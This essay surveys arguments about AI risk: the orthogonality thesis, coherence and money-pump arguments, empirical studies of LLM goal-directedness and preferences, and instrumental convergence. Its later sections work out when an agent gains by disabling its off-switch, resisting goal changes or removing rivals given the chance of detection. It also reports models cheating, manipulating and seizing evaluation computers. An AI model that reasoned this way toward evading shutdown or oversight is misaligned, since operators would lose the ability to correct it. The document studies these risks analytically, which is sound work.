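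A typewriter can produce any page of text. It doesn't follow that a sonnet is as easy to type as a row of x's, or that the next page will probably be nonsense. Discussions of the orthogonality thesis often slide between three claims that are just as different:

1. Almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible.
2. Almost any pairing is equally easy to build.
3. Dangerous pairings are likely.

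Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. He says in a footnote that this does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. He also doesn't think all goals would be equally easy to build in, since he expects that a machine that calculates pi would probably be easier to build than a benevolent one.

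In a stronger version of the thesis, described in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, an agent needs no special complication in its thinking to pursue a goal, beyond whatever makes the goal itself hard. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could easily work out how to make a great many, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way. Getting a goal into the machine is a separate problem for the developer, and some designs accept only certain kinds of goal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that Arbital mentions, can have goals only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to a goal like making diamonds.

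The risk that a superintelligence will have a dangerous goal depends on how its goal is chosen, as well as on how many possible goals are dangerous. People sometimes overlook this when they argue that a superintelligence will probably have a dangerous goal because most possible goals leave no room for human welfare. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 possible goals are dangerous. If developers picked a goal by lottery, the risk would be 99.9 per cent, but if they had a method that hit the safe goal nine times out of ten, it would be 10 per cent. The philosopher Gallow uses randomly selected desires in a mathematical model, but nobody chooses a real system's goals that way. Armstrong expects designers to aim at a narrow target, and says that for them the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence won't correct their mistakes. How often they would miss is an empirical question that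 depends on how training shapes goals.

The modest claim still gives us a reason to check what a system values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents the thesis as the claim that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will value human welfare or moral good. Similarly, an engineer who learns that a bridge could collapse has to inspect it, even though she doesn't know that it will.

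### The charge that "intelligence" changes its meaning

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in the narrow sense, but they doubt that it can support the conclusion people draw from it. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reduces the argument for danger to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" in the first premise refers to a mind like ours but far better in virtually every domain, while in the second it refers to skill in serving a goal that someone has already set. If the word means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

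The argument could use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, either general or narrow. A mind with general intelligence could presumably think about its goals and change them, as people do. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to have fun, and let the child win. A mind with only narrow intelligence seems harmless. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board, and it would have to act outside the game to become dangerous.

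Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary Go program far better than today's. People who fear such a program suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. They do not suppose that it would think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a machine capable of the first two thoughts would not have the third.

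The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that being able to consider a thought differs from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence keeps it from concluding that it is. The Go machine can likewise consider whether something matters more than winning, but if "matters" means "matters for my goal", it will conclude that nothing does.

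Häggström describes what would happen if a paperclip maximizer considered switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals would be its present one, so it would choose whichever led to more paperclips. That would nearly always mean keeping its present goal. Häggström allows exceptions, such as a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer adopts the new goal, and promises to maintain 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

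Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe cases where others can read a machine's goal and treat the machine accordingly. They conclude that some pairings of goal and intelligence would not last in some environments, though each could last in another. They suggest that in fierce competition, machines might even converge on nearly the same utility function, the one that best influenced other machines. This gives no reason to expect machines with that function to be kind, and they say their analysis does not weaken the arguments about risk.

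Häggström's reply answers the charge of ambiguity fairly well. The argument for danger depends on a machine that can outplan people across many domains, and narrow intelligence can be that broad. It is still unclear whether such a machine would keep its goal. People do revise theirs, and Müller and Cannon point out that we often do so when two goals conflict and we have to decide which matters more. A machine with a single goal would have no such conflict, but one with many half-formed goals might change considerably as it thought them over. Häggström himself suspects that people are flexible because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. His reply is therefore stronger for the paperclip maximizer than for a machine whose motives are as muddled as ours. Müller and Cannon grant that they may be wrong, and that a machine with only narrow intelligence could do very significant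 damage.

### Whether moral truth would move a machine

Häggström concedes that his reasoning is partly circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. That assumption would be false if any sufficiently intelligent mind had to adopt the true morality. This would require that objective moral truths exist (moral realism), that a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would make it act on them (a form of moral internalism). Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but won't give it a probability of zero.

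Moral realism and internalism each have respectable support. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, around 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

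Dung, a philosopher at Erlangen-Nürnberg, argues that even strong internalism would not protect anyone. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement comes with some motivation. They can accept that a professor might write excellent books on ethics and be completely unmoved by what the books recommend, but they will say that the professor doesn't sincerely judge that cruelty is wrong. By the same standard, a machine that outputs "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips has not made a genuine moral judgement, but this does not protect its victims.

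Critics could insist that a machine without good values lacks real understanding, and so real intelligence. Arbital answers that an agent able to build structures around a star to capture its energy is no less powerful if we redefine "intelligent" to exclude it. For the objection to matter in practice, critics have to show that such a machine would also plan or predict worse.

Some authors argue that intelligence and values are linked. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, so it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve what an organism needs to survive and flourish, so an absolute separation of intelligence from values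 is unrealistic. These arguments concern which pairings of intelligence and values are easy or likely. Railton does not claim that every superintelligence must be moral, and the values an organism needs for its own survival need not include much concern for other species. Dung adds that developers can already train systems to excel at almost any reward, including a meaningless one, though he leaves open whether that will hold for a system that can do a wide range of complex tasks in the real world.

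Even if moral knowledge did motivate a machine, it might not keep us safe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so a perfectly moral machine would have strong reasons to turn us into something that produces it more efficiently. He proposed a compromise in which the machine would get nearly the whole accessible universe and we would keep one galaxy, perhaps the Milky Way.

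In an earlier review, *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examined four possible weak points in Omohundro's and Bostrom's theory: moral realism, goals that contradict themselves by referring to themselves, the untidiness of human motives, and the physicist Max Tegmark's question of whether a goal would keep a definite meaning as a machine's understanding of physics improved. Häggström judged the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thought they were a reason for caution about any prediction drawn from the theory.

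### Direction and size

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the thesis but distinguishes goals from intelligence much as Bostrom does. An agent's values determine which goals it pursues, and its intelligence determines how effectively it achieves them.

An AI system needs both high intelligence and a harmful goal to be dangerous on a large scale. A paperclip maximizer with little intelligence would make a few paperclips and harm nobody, while a superintelligence that wanted what its makers intended could have enormous effects that people welcomed. Defenders of the argument who say that goals matter more than intelligence are right in one respect, because making a system more intelligent does not correct its goal. If a paperclip maximizer is already doing harm, a more intelligent version will do more.

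## Whether trained AI systems pursue goals consistently

The argument about obstacles assumes a system that steadily pursues a result and corrects its course when something gets in the way. Operators would have little to fear from a plan to disable the off-switch if the system drifted to something else before finishing it. But the system only has to be this consistent for as long as the plan takes. Russell's coffee robot could forget about coffee every evening and still have a reason, during its few minutes of work, to keep people away from its switch.

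Some defenders of the argument expect any sufficiently capable system to pursue its goals consistently, because an inconsistent one would keep losing things it values. Researchers have begun to measure whether the systems developers train are consistent, which is a separate question.

### The argument from sure losses

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank is worth a slightly lower salary to her. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large.

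She starts with contract A and pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for C. She then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. Philosophers call an agent that anyone can exploit like this a money pump.

If she knew all the offers in advance, she could escape by stopping at C. Gustafsson therefore changes the order. The dean first offers to let her keep A for $20, with no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer B, and then C if she refuses that too. Working backwards, she sees that she would take C over A at the last step, so she would accept B one step earlier, because she prefers B to C. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with B. She prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, so she pays to keep a contract she already had.

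Defenders of the argument combine such stories with the expected utility theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit a utility function if and only if its preferences obey four rules:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
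- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and some third thing to a coin toss between B and that same thing.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The academic breaks the rule of transitivity. If breaking any of the rules of expected utility theory turns an agent into a money pump, and if training removes such waste, then advanced systems will act as if they were maximizing expected utility.

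### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no theorem proves agents are liable to avoidable losses unless their preferences fit a utility function. The expected utility theorem establishes which preferences fit such a function, but not that agents with other preferences incur losses. The case for losses has to rely on money-pump arguments, which depend on further assumptions about how an agent makes decisions.

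Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and has no preference between them. If she valued them exactly equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. She may well still have no preference, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent the preferences of an agent with such gaps.

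A trader might try to exploit the gap by swapping her egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet she ends up a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Having given up the egg, she would then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. If she knows the offers in advance and can think ahead, this policy protects her against every money pump for completeness, and it never makes her act against her preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three rules assume completeness, so they don't apply to her.

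Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether an agent's choices may depend on past offers. Gustafsson holds that a rational agent considers only the options still open to it, so what it gave up earlier is irrelevant. Thornley replies that a forecast about AI requires a claim about what advanced systems will do, which a standard of rationality doesn't provide. Thornley has the better case on forecasting, because training that penalizes waste would reward an agent with complete preferences and an agent that remembers what it turned down equally.

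Others share his doubts. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by Christian Tarsney, assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, but Tarsney doubts that the threat of sure losses justifies this assumption. He refers readers to Thornley and the philosopher Adam Bales. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) also cites Bales for the point that AI agents may not be well described as optimizing goals at all.

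None of this shows that advanced systems will have gaps in their preferences. Whether they do depends on how they are trained. A system could also fit a utility function and be harmless, as a translation program would if it always chose the most accurate sentence.

### Two ways training goes wrong

Developers who train a system by reward adjust it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it. The resulting system can differ from what they wanted in two ways.

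Reward misspecification occurs when the reward measures something slightly different from what the developers care about. Thorstad describes an agent meant to keep tomatoes watered. Its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

In goal misgeneralization, the score may correctly measure what the designers want, but the system learns a different goal that worked just as well in training. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Collecting keys had always helped it open chests, and it came to pursue keys as well. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

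A better scoring rule would have fixed the tomato agent, while the key collector needed more varied training. Each agent kept making the same mistake, and an agent that consistent can also act to prevent interference with what it is doing. A system whose mistakes vary from one time to the next poses a different kind of hazard.

### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from January, tried to find out which kind of failure dominates. They split a model's error into two parts:

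error = bias² + variance

If the right answer to a question is A, a model that answers C every time has only bias, while one that scatters its answers over B, C and D has a good deal of variance. Hägele and colleagues calculated the share of error that comes from variance, where 0 means all errors are systematic and 1 means all are random. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

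The models' errors became more random the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but the pattern also held when Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked one question about disconnecting it.

On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more systematic errors than smaller ones, but on the hardest questions, errors tended to become more random as the models grew, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that failures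 of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurements support, partly because the measure is a ratio. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 20 and a variance of 20, and a larger one has 2 and 8. Variance's share of the error rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although the larger model is more accurate and varies less. The measure also compares separate attempts, so a model that took up a different aim each time and pursued it persistently for an hour would look random, but it could still disable a switch during that hour.

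Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect randomness. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave optimize one fixed thing. But developers don't pick systems or their goals at random, and AI companies put great effort into training agents that finish tasks. The most important qualification, which the paper itself makes, is that its tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve, as when a more capable tomato agent finds a bucket more reliably.

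### Effort towards a given goal

A model can also fail at a task because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate this from lack of ability. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. Suppose that picking blocks at random gives an average tower of 15 cm, that a model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and that its towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's measuring skill by having it measure single blocks in a separate task.

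In one study, eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attempted each task 30 times, with three, four and five blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first stage of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still did not make full use of its abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

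These models date from early 2025 or before, and the tests excluded models that reason at length before answering and covered only goals given in the prompt. A model trained to be brief might stop measuring because of that training, so a low score doesn't show that it lacks goals of its own. A newer test, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that irrelevant cues resembling goals could sway an agent, but that the agent did well when it had to reach an instrumental goal on the way.

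### Consistent answers and what they predict

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which the model would prefer. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three events would form a cycle, in which it prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. A utility function also fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

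GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's. Larger models were less favourable than smaller ones to futures in which their preferences had changed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

Later work complicates the idea that each model has one utility function. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models make repeated comparisons, including in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain the inconsistencies.

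Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model contains several internally consistent rankings and may use a different one for each answer. On the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five, though their method is less reliable with that many. Some models also needed several rankings for factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger, so part of the effect may come from confusion rather than conflicting values. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) report a related failure in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, where models estimate what a person would pay for things, though those estimates are guesses about someone else's preferences.

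These results don't flatly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who found the fewest cycles in the largest models. Chawla and colleagues tested models with at most 35 billion parameters, and their test is stricter because it counts some inconsistencies that fall short of a full cycle.

It matters more whether consistent answers affect anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the earlier procedure with seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in some cases and low in others.

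Offering a prize that would fund an outcome the models favoured made no detectable difference to the quality of their writing. Other language models, judging the texts without knowing the prize, preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Texts written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. Prizes that funded something harmful made the work worse. The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, and writing quality is only one thing a preference could influence. Still, the argument depends on goals changing what a system does to bring about an outcome, and Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that these preferences did so.

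### Human aims and high scores

Russell gives an example of reward misspecification on a larger scale. People ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and within weeks it has given everyone tumours to test millions of drugs. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini doubt that systems built on language models would behave like this. According to Thorstad, they think such models show a high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly worded request.

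Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused, citing unnecessary harm. He argues that the standard examples of misspecified rewards and misgeneralized goals rely on very simple systems, and that errors should become less likely and less extreme as training covers more situations. He also points out that a system can be misaligned in trivial ways, such as by caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument needs a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, or one whose other goals can outweigh that concern.

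GPT-4o's reply is good evidence that the model understands the request, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do with a laboratory and a deadline. Zhou and Ackerman's result is also relevant, because if a model's alarming answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of how it behaves, its reassuring answers may be equally weak evidence.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected to the assumption that an AI system has a single narrow goal. Other goals can limit what a system does to achieve any one of them. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his aims, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A model that has absorbed human aims from human writing might hold back in the same way. But having many goals protects people only if some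 of them concern people and carry enough weight. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe has many odd preferences, but they don't protect people in this way.

Much therefore depends on what training adds to the aims a model picks up from text. Hägele and colleagues note that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act like optimizers. According to the published introduction to his 2026 Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents took over the computers running their evaluation.

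Moral understanding is a weak defence against score-chasing, since a model can know that it is cheating and still do it. Score-chasing also doesn't require a goal that lasts from one task to the next. A model may try to pass software tests in one task and get a high mark for an essay in another, and anyone who compared its behaviour across tasks might conclude that it had no stable aim. During each task, however, it would be pursuing a definite result, and a rule against cheating could block that result.

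## How a goal gives a reason to remove what blocks it

A system that pursues a specific result, even for a single task, has reasons to care about anything that affects whether it gets that result. Some of these reasons are specific to one goal. For example, a paperclip machine has a use for steel wire that a ticket-booking assistant doesn't have. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis concerns reasons that hardly depend on the goal. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that it has these reasons.

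Bostrom lists five convergent goals: surviving, keeping one's final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring more resources. Removing obstacles is not on the list. An agent with a reason to keep running has a reason to disable its off-switch only if the expected benefit outweighs the risk.

### Bostrom's five goals and their exceptions

An agent with any goal that reaches some way into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because it can usually do something to help if it is still around later. That is why Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stay on, and why a similar robot in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) keeps out of the way of trucks. An agent loses this reason when its presence makes no difference, for example because it has finished or a replacement would do the job equally well. Omohundro (2013),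 in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that even a system with many copies will usually protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs. This argument seems weak for exact copies that can check each other's code, but stronger for a successor that somebody else builds.

An agent also has a reason to keep its final goals as they are. If it wants something else next year, it will work for something else next year, and its present goal will suffer. This applies only to final goals, since an agent should change its instrumental goals whenever it learns of a better route. Bostrom considers keeping one's goals more fundamental than survival for software, which can move to another machine or make an exact duplicate of itself. He gives four exceptions:

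- Other agents can read its goals, and will deal only with an agent that values keeping its word for its own sake.
- Other agents care what its goals are, and it has a reason to please or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever affect a decision.

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, doubts the first exception. He thinks an agent that needed its partners' trust would keep its real goal and show them a false one. He adds that Bostrom's larger argument assumes stable goals, an assumption that would be less plausible if agents changed their goals so readily. On the first point, Danaher overlooks Bostrom's condition that the partners can verify the goal, which would expose the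 pretence. His second objection is stronger, although in most of the exceptions the agent changes its goal because doing so serves its present goal better.

Cognitive enhancement and information both lead to better decisions, so they are useful for most goals. The wedding guest expected 88 from the train and 70 from driving. Suppose a phone call would tell her in advance whether the train will arrive in time for the ceremony. Four times out of five it will, and she takes the train for 100. Otherwise she drives, for an expected 70 instead of the 40 that the late train would give her. The call raises her expected utility to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94, so it is worth 6 to her, whereas a weather forecast that wouldn't change her choice is worth nothing.

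Bostrom's exceptions here are mostly cases where enhancing an agent's thinking isn't worth the resources it takes. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may not need the expert's knowledge, and thinking takes time, memory and energy. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. But an agent that could become the first superintelligence, and whose goals have no natural limit, would value enhancement very highly, because it might then shape the whole future to suit them.

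Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials and effort. But inventing it, learning to use it and fitting it in with existing equipment take resources, and not everyone benefits. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have been right about their own interests. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence without rivals would want most of the technologies that help it shape the world, but that it might leave some undeveloped. For instance, it may have no use for a technology, or fear that rebels would use it if its rule broke down.

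The last convergent goal is to acquire resources, because with good enough technology almost any matter or energy becomes useful for almost any goal. Bostrom argues that an agent able to build one self-copying spacecraft could settle much of the reachable universe using only the resources needed for the first launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter for computers and defences. Discounting the future wouldn't stop the expansion, because the agent would give less weight both to what it gains in a hundred million years and to the resources it uses on launches then.

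A modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them, but checks because it might have miscounted. If the first check leaves a 1 per cent chance of error and each further check halves it, the next three reduce it by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 percentage points. Each check still helps a little, so an agent with nothing better to do would keep checking and keep gathering resources to check with. But if each check had any real downside, the agent would soon stop. Bostrom also makes exceptions for agents that lack easy ways to collect or use resources, and for agents that arrive after competitors have taken everything within reach. He says that other powerful superintelligences complicate all five of the instrumental goals he describes, in ways nobody fully understands.

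### How Omohundro's drives differ

Omohundro defined his drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he too described a default that designers can change. His list includes many of the same drives but gives more prominence to efficiency, since a system gains by moving energy, memory or computing time from parts where an extra unit helps little to parts where it helps more.

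Unlike Bostrom's five, Omohundro's list also includes a drive to protect the measurement of success from corruption. A chess robot might keep a register of the games it has won. If its goal is a high number in the register, it can raise the number without playing, much as rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button and refused food. Omohundro says the problem doesn't arise if the goal refers to what happens in the world, such as winning games. A robot with that goal needs the register only as an accurate record, but a robot whose goal is a high number has a reason to stop anyone from resetting the register.

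Omohundro and Bostrom disagree more deeply about rationality. Omohundro expects a system that can redesign itself to remove all its irrationalities if doing so takes few enough resources, because any of them might someday cause it a loss. Very different systems would then end up maximizing expected utility. Bostrom sees no general reason for a system to remove them all, since an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs. His more cautious view fits better with Thornley's point that an agent can avoid sure losses without having complete preferences.

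Recent critics question how much follows from either list. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) reports an argument that "instrumental divergence" is also natural, since agents with different goals may pursue different means. Agents can share some means and differ in others, just as drivers all need fuel but take different roads. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a more serious gap. Something that helps with one of an agent's goals may not help with its goals taken together, as with Thorstad and the bank. A hospital robot with the goals of delivering medicines and obeying nurses has a reason to stay on, but also a reason to let a nurse switch it off.

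### When removing an off-switch pays

The simplest case is an agent that cares only about finishing one job. If nobody interferes, it succeeds with probability 0.9, but there is a 0.2 chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

It could also disable the switch. This takes time away from the job, which lowers its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.85. With probability d, the operators catch it and end the run. Otherwise nobody can stop it. Its overall chance of success is therefore 0.85 × (1 − d), which is more than 0.72 when d is below about 0.15.

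An agent that the operators would catch 40 per cent of the time has a 51 per cent chance of success if it tries to disable the switch, so it leaves the switch alone. If they would catch it only 5 per cent of the time, its chance rises to about 81 per cent, and it disables the switch. The agent's goal and its indifference to the operators' wishes are the same in both cases. An agent that becomes more capable may get better at hiding its actions or choosing when to act, so it could go from leaving the switch alone to disabling it without any change in its goal.

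The comparison can be written for any numbers. If p is the chance of success without interference, s the chance of a shutdown and c the cost of removal, the agent does better by removing the switch when

(p − c) × (1 − d) > p × (1 − s)

If removal takes no resources, this reduces to d < s, meaning the agent removes the obstacle when its operators are less likely to catch it than to switch it off.

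Whether the agent gains by disabling the switch therefore depends on how likely the operators are to use it, as well as on the agent's skill. If they would switch it off only one time in twenty, leaving the switch alone gives 0.855, and disabling it can't do better even with no risk of discovery. If they would switch it off half the time, leaving the switch alone gives 0.45, and trying to disable it is better whenever d is below about 0.47. Operators are most likely to use the switch on a system they distrust, which gives that system the strongest reason to disable it.

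In a February 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that discussions of risk need this kind of comparison. He thinks many of them, including some of his own earlier work, were too vague about how an incentive to seek power weighs against an AI's other options and motives. He compares an AI's best option that involves going rogue, meaning seeking power in ways nobody intended, with its best option that doesn't. One of his examples is an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. She has to weigh what the money would do for her, her chances of getting away with it, what happens if she fails, how she feels about stealing, and how satisfied she is with her honest salary. The off-switch calculation includes values for the honest option (0.72) and for failure (zero), but not how the agent regards the act itself.

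### Four kinds of obstacle

The same method works for other obstacles if we change the value of leaving them alone. The figures in the table are invented, and the value of removal stays at 0.85 × (1 − d) to make the cases easy to compare.

| Obstacle | Chance of success if the agent leaves it alone | Removal pays when d is below |
|---|---|---|
| An off-switch that operators use with probability 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
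| A 0.2 chance that operators give the agent a new goal, which serves the old one half as well | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| A rival that blocks the goal with probability 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Another company's claim on computers that would raise the agent's chance from 0.72 to 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

An agent given a new goal keeps running but pursues something else. If the new goal has nothing to do with the old one, the change is as bad as a shutdown by the agent's present standards. If the two overlap, the agent loses less and has less reason to resist. The change can also be worse than a shutdown, as in Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Suppose the agent's present utility function puts that outcome at −0.45, where success counts as 1 and achieving nothing as 0. Leaving the operators alone is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.45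 = 0.63, and removing them is the better choice as long as d is below about 0.26. The agent should therefore resist small corrections less than reversals.

A threat can make an agent accept a change of goals. Omohundro expects a defeated military system to accept a change that keeps some of its original goals rather than be completely destroyed. He also expects a very poor system to accept payment for promoting a marketer's products.

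Unlike an off-switch, a rival can grow stronger while the agent waits. On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a superintelligence doesn't control when people might build a competitor, and they think this could push a young system into acting too soon. The table shows why, since an agent with a 0.6 chance of being blocked gains even from an attempt that is more likely to fail than to succeed. But rivals can also fight back, so a contest between equals would probably lower the agent's chance of success by far more than the 0.05 assumed here. If it lowered that chance by 0.4, the agent would gain from fighting only when d was below 0.28.

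In the computer example, the other company has something that would help the agent but doesn't threaten it. The arithmetic is the same as for the switch, because an agent that maximizes expected utility treats a missed gain like a loss of the same size. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might get what others have. But resources often have substitutes. If the agent can rent equally good computers elsewhere, and paying for them takes 0.03 off its chance of success, it has a 0.87 chance with no risk of discovery, which is better than theft at any value of d.

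### Going round, persuading and bargaining

Renting shows that removing an obstacle has to be better than every other plan the agent can think of, as well as better than doing nothing. For example, an agent might work faster and usually finish before its operators check on it. If this halves the chance of a shutdown, the agent's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and disabling the switch is better only when d is below about 0.05.

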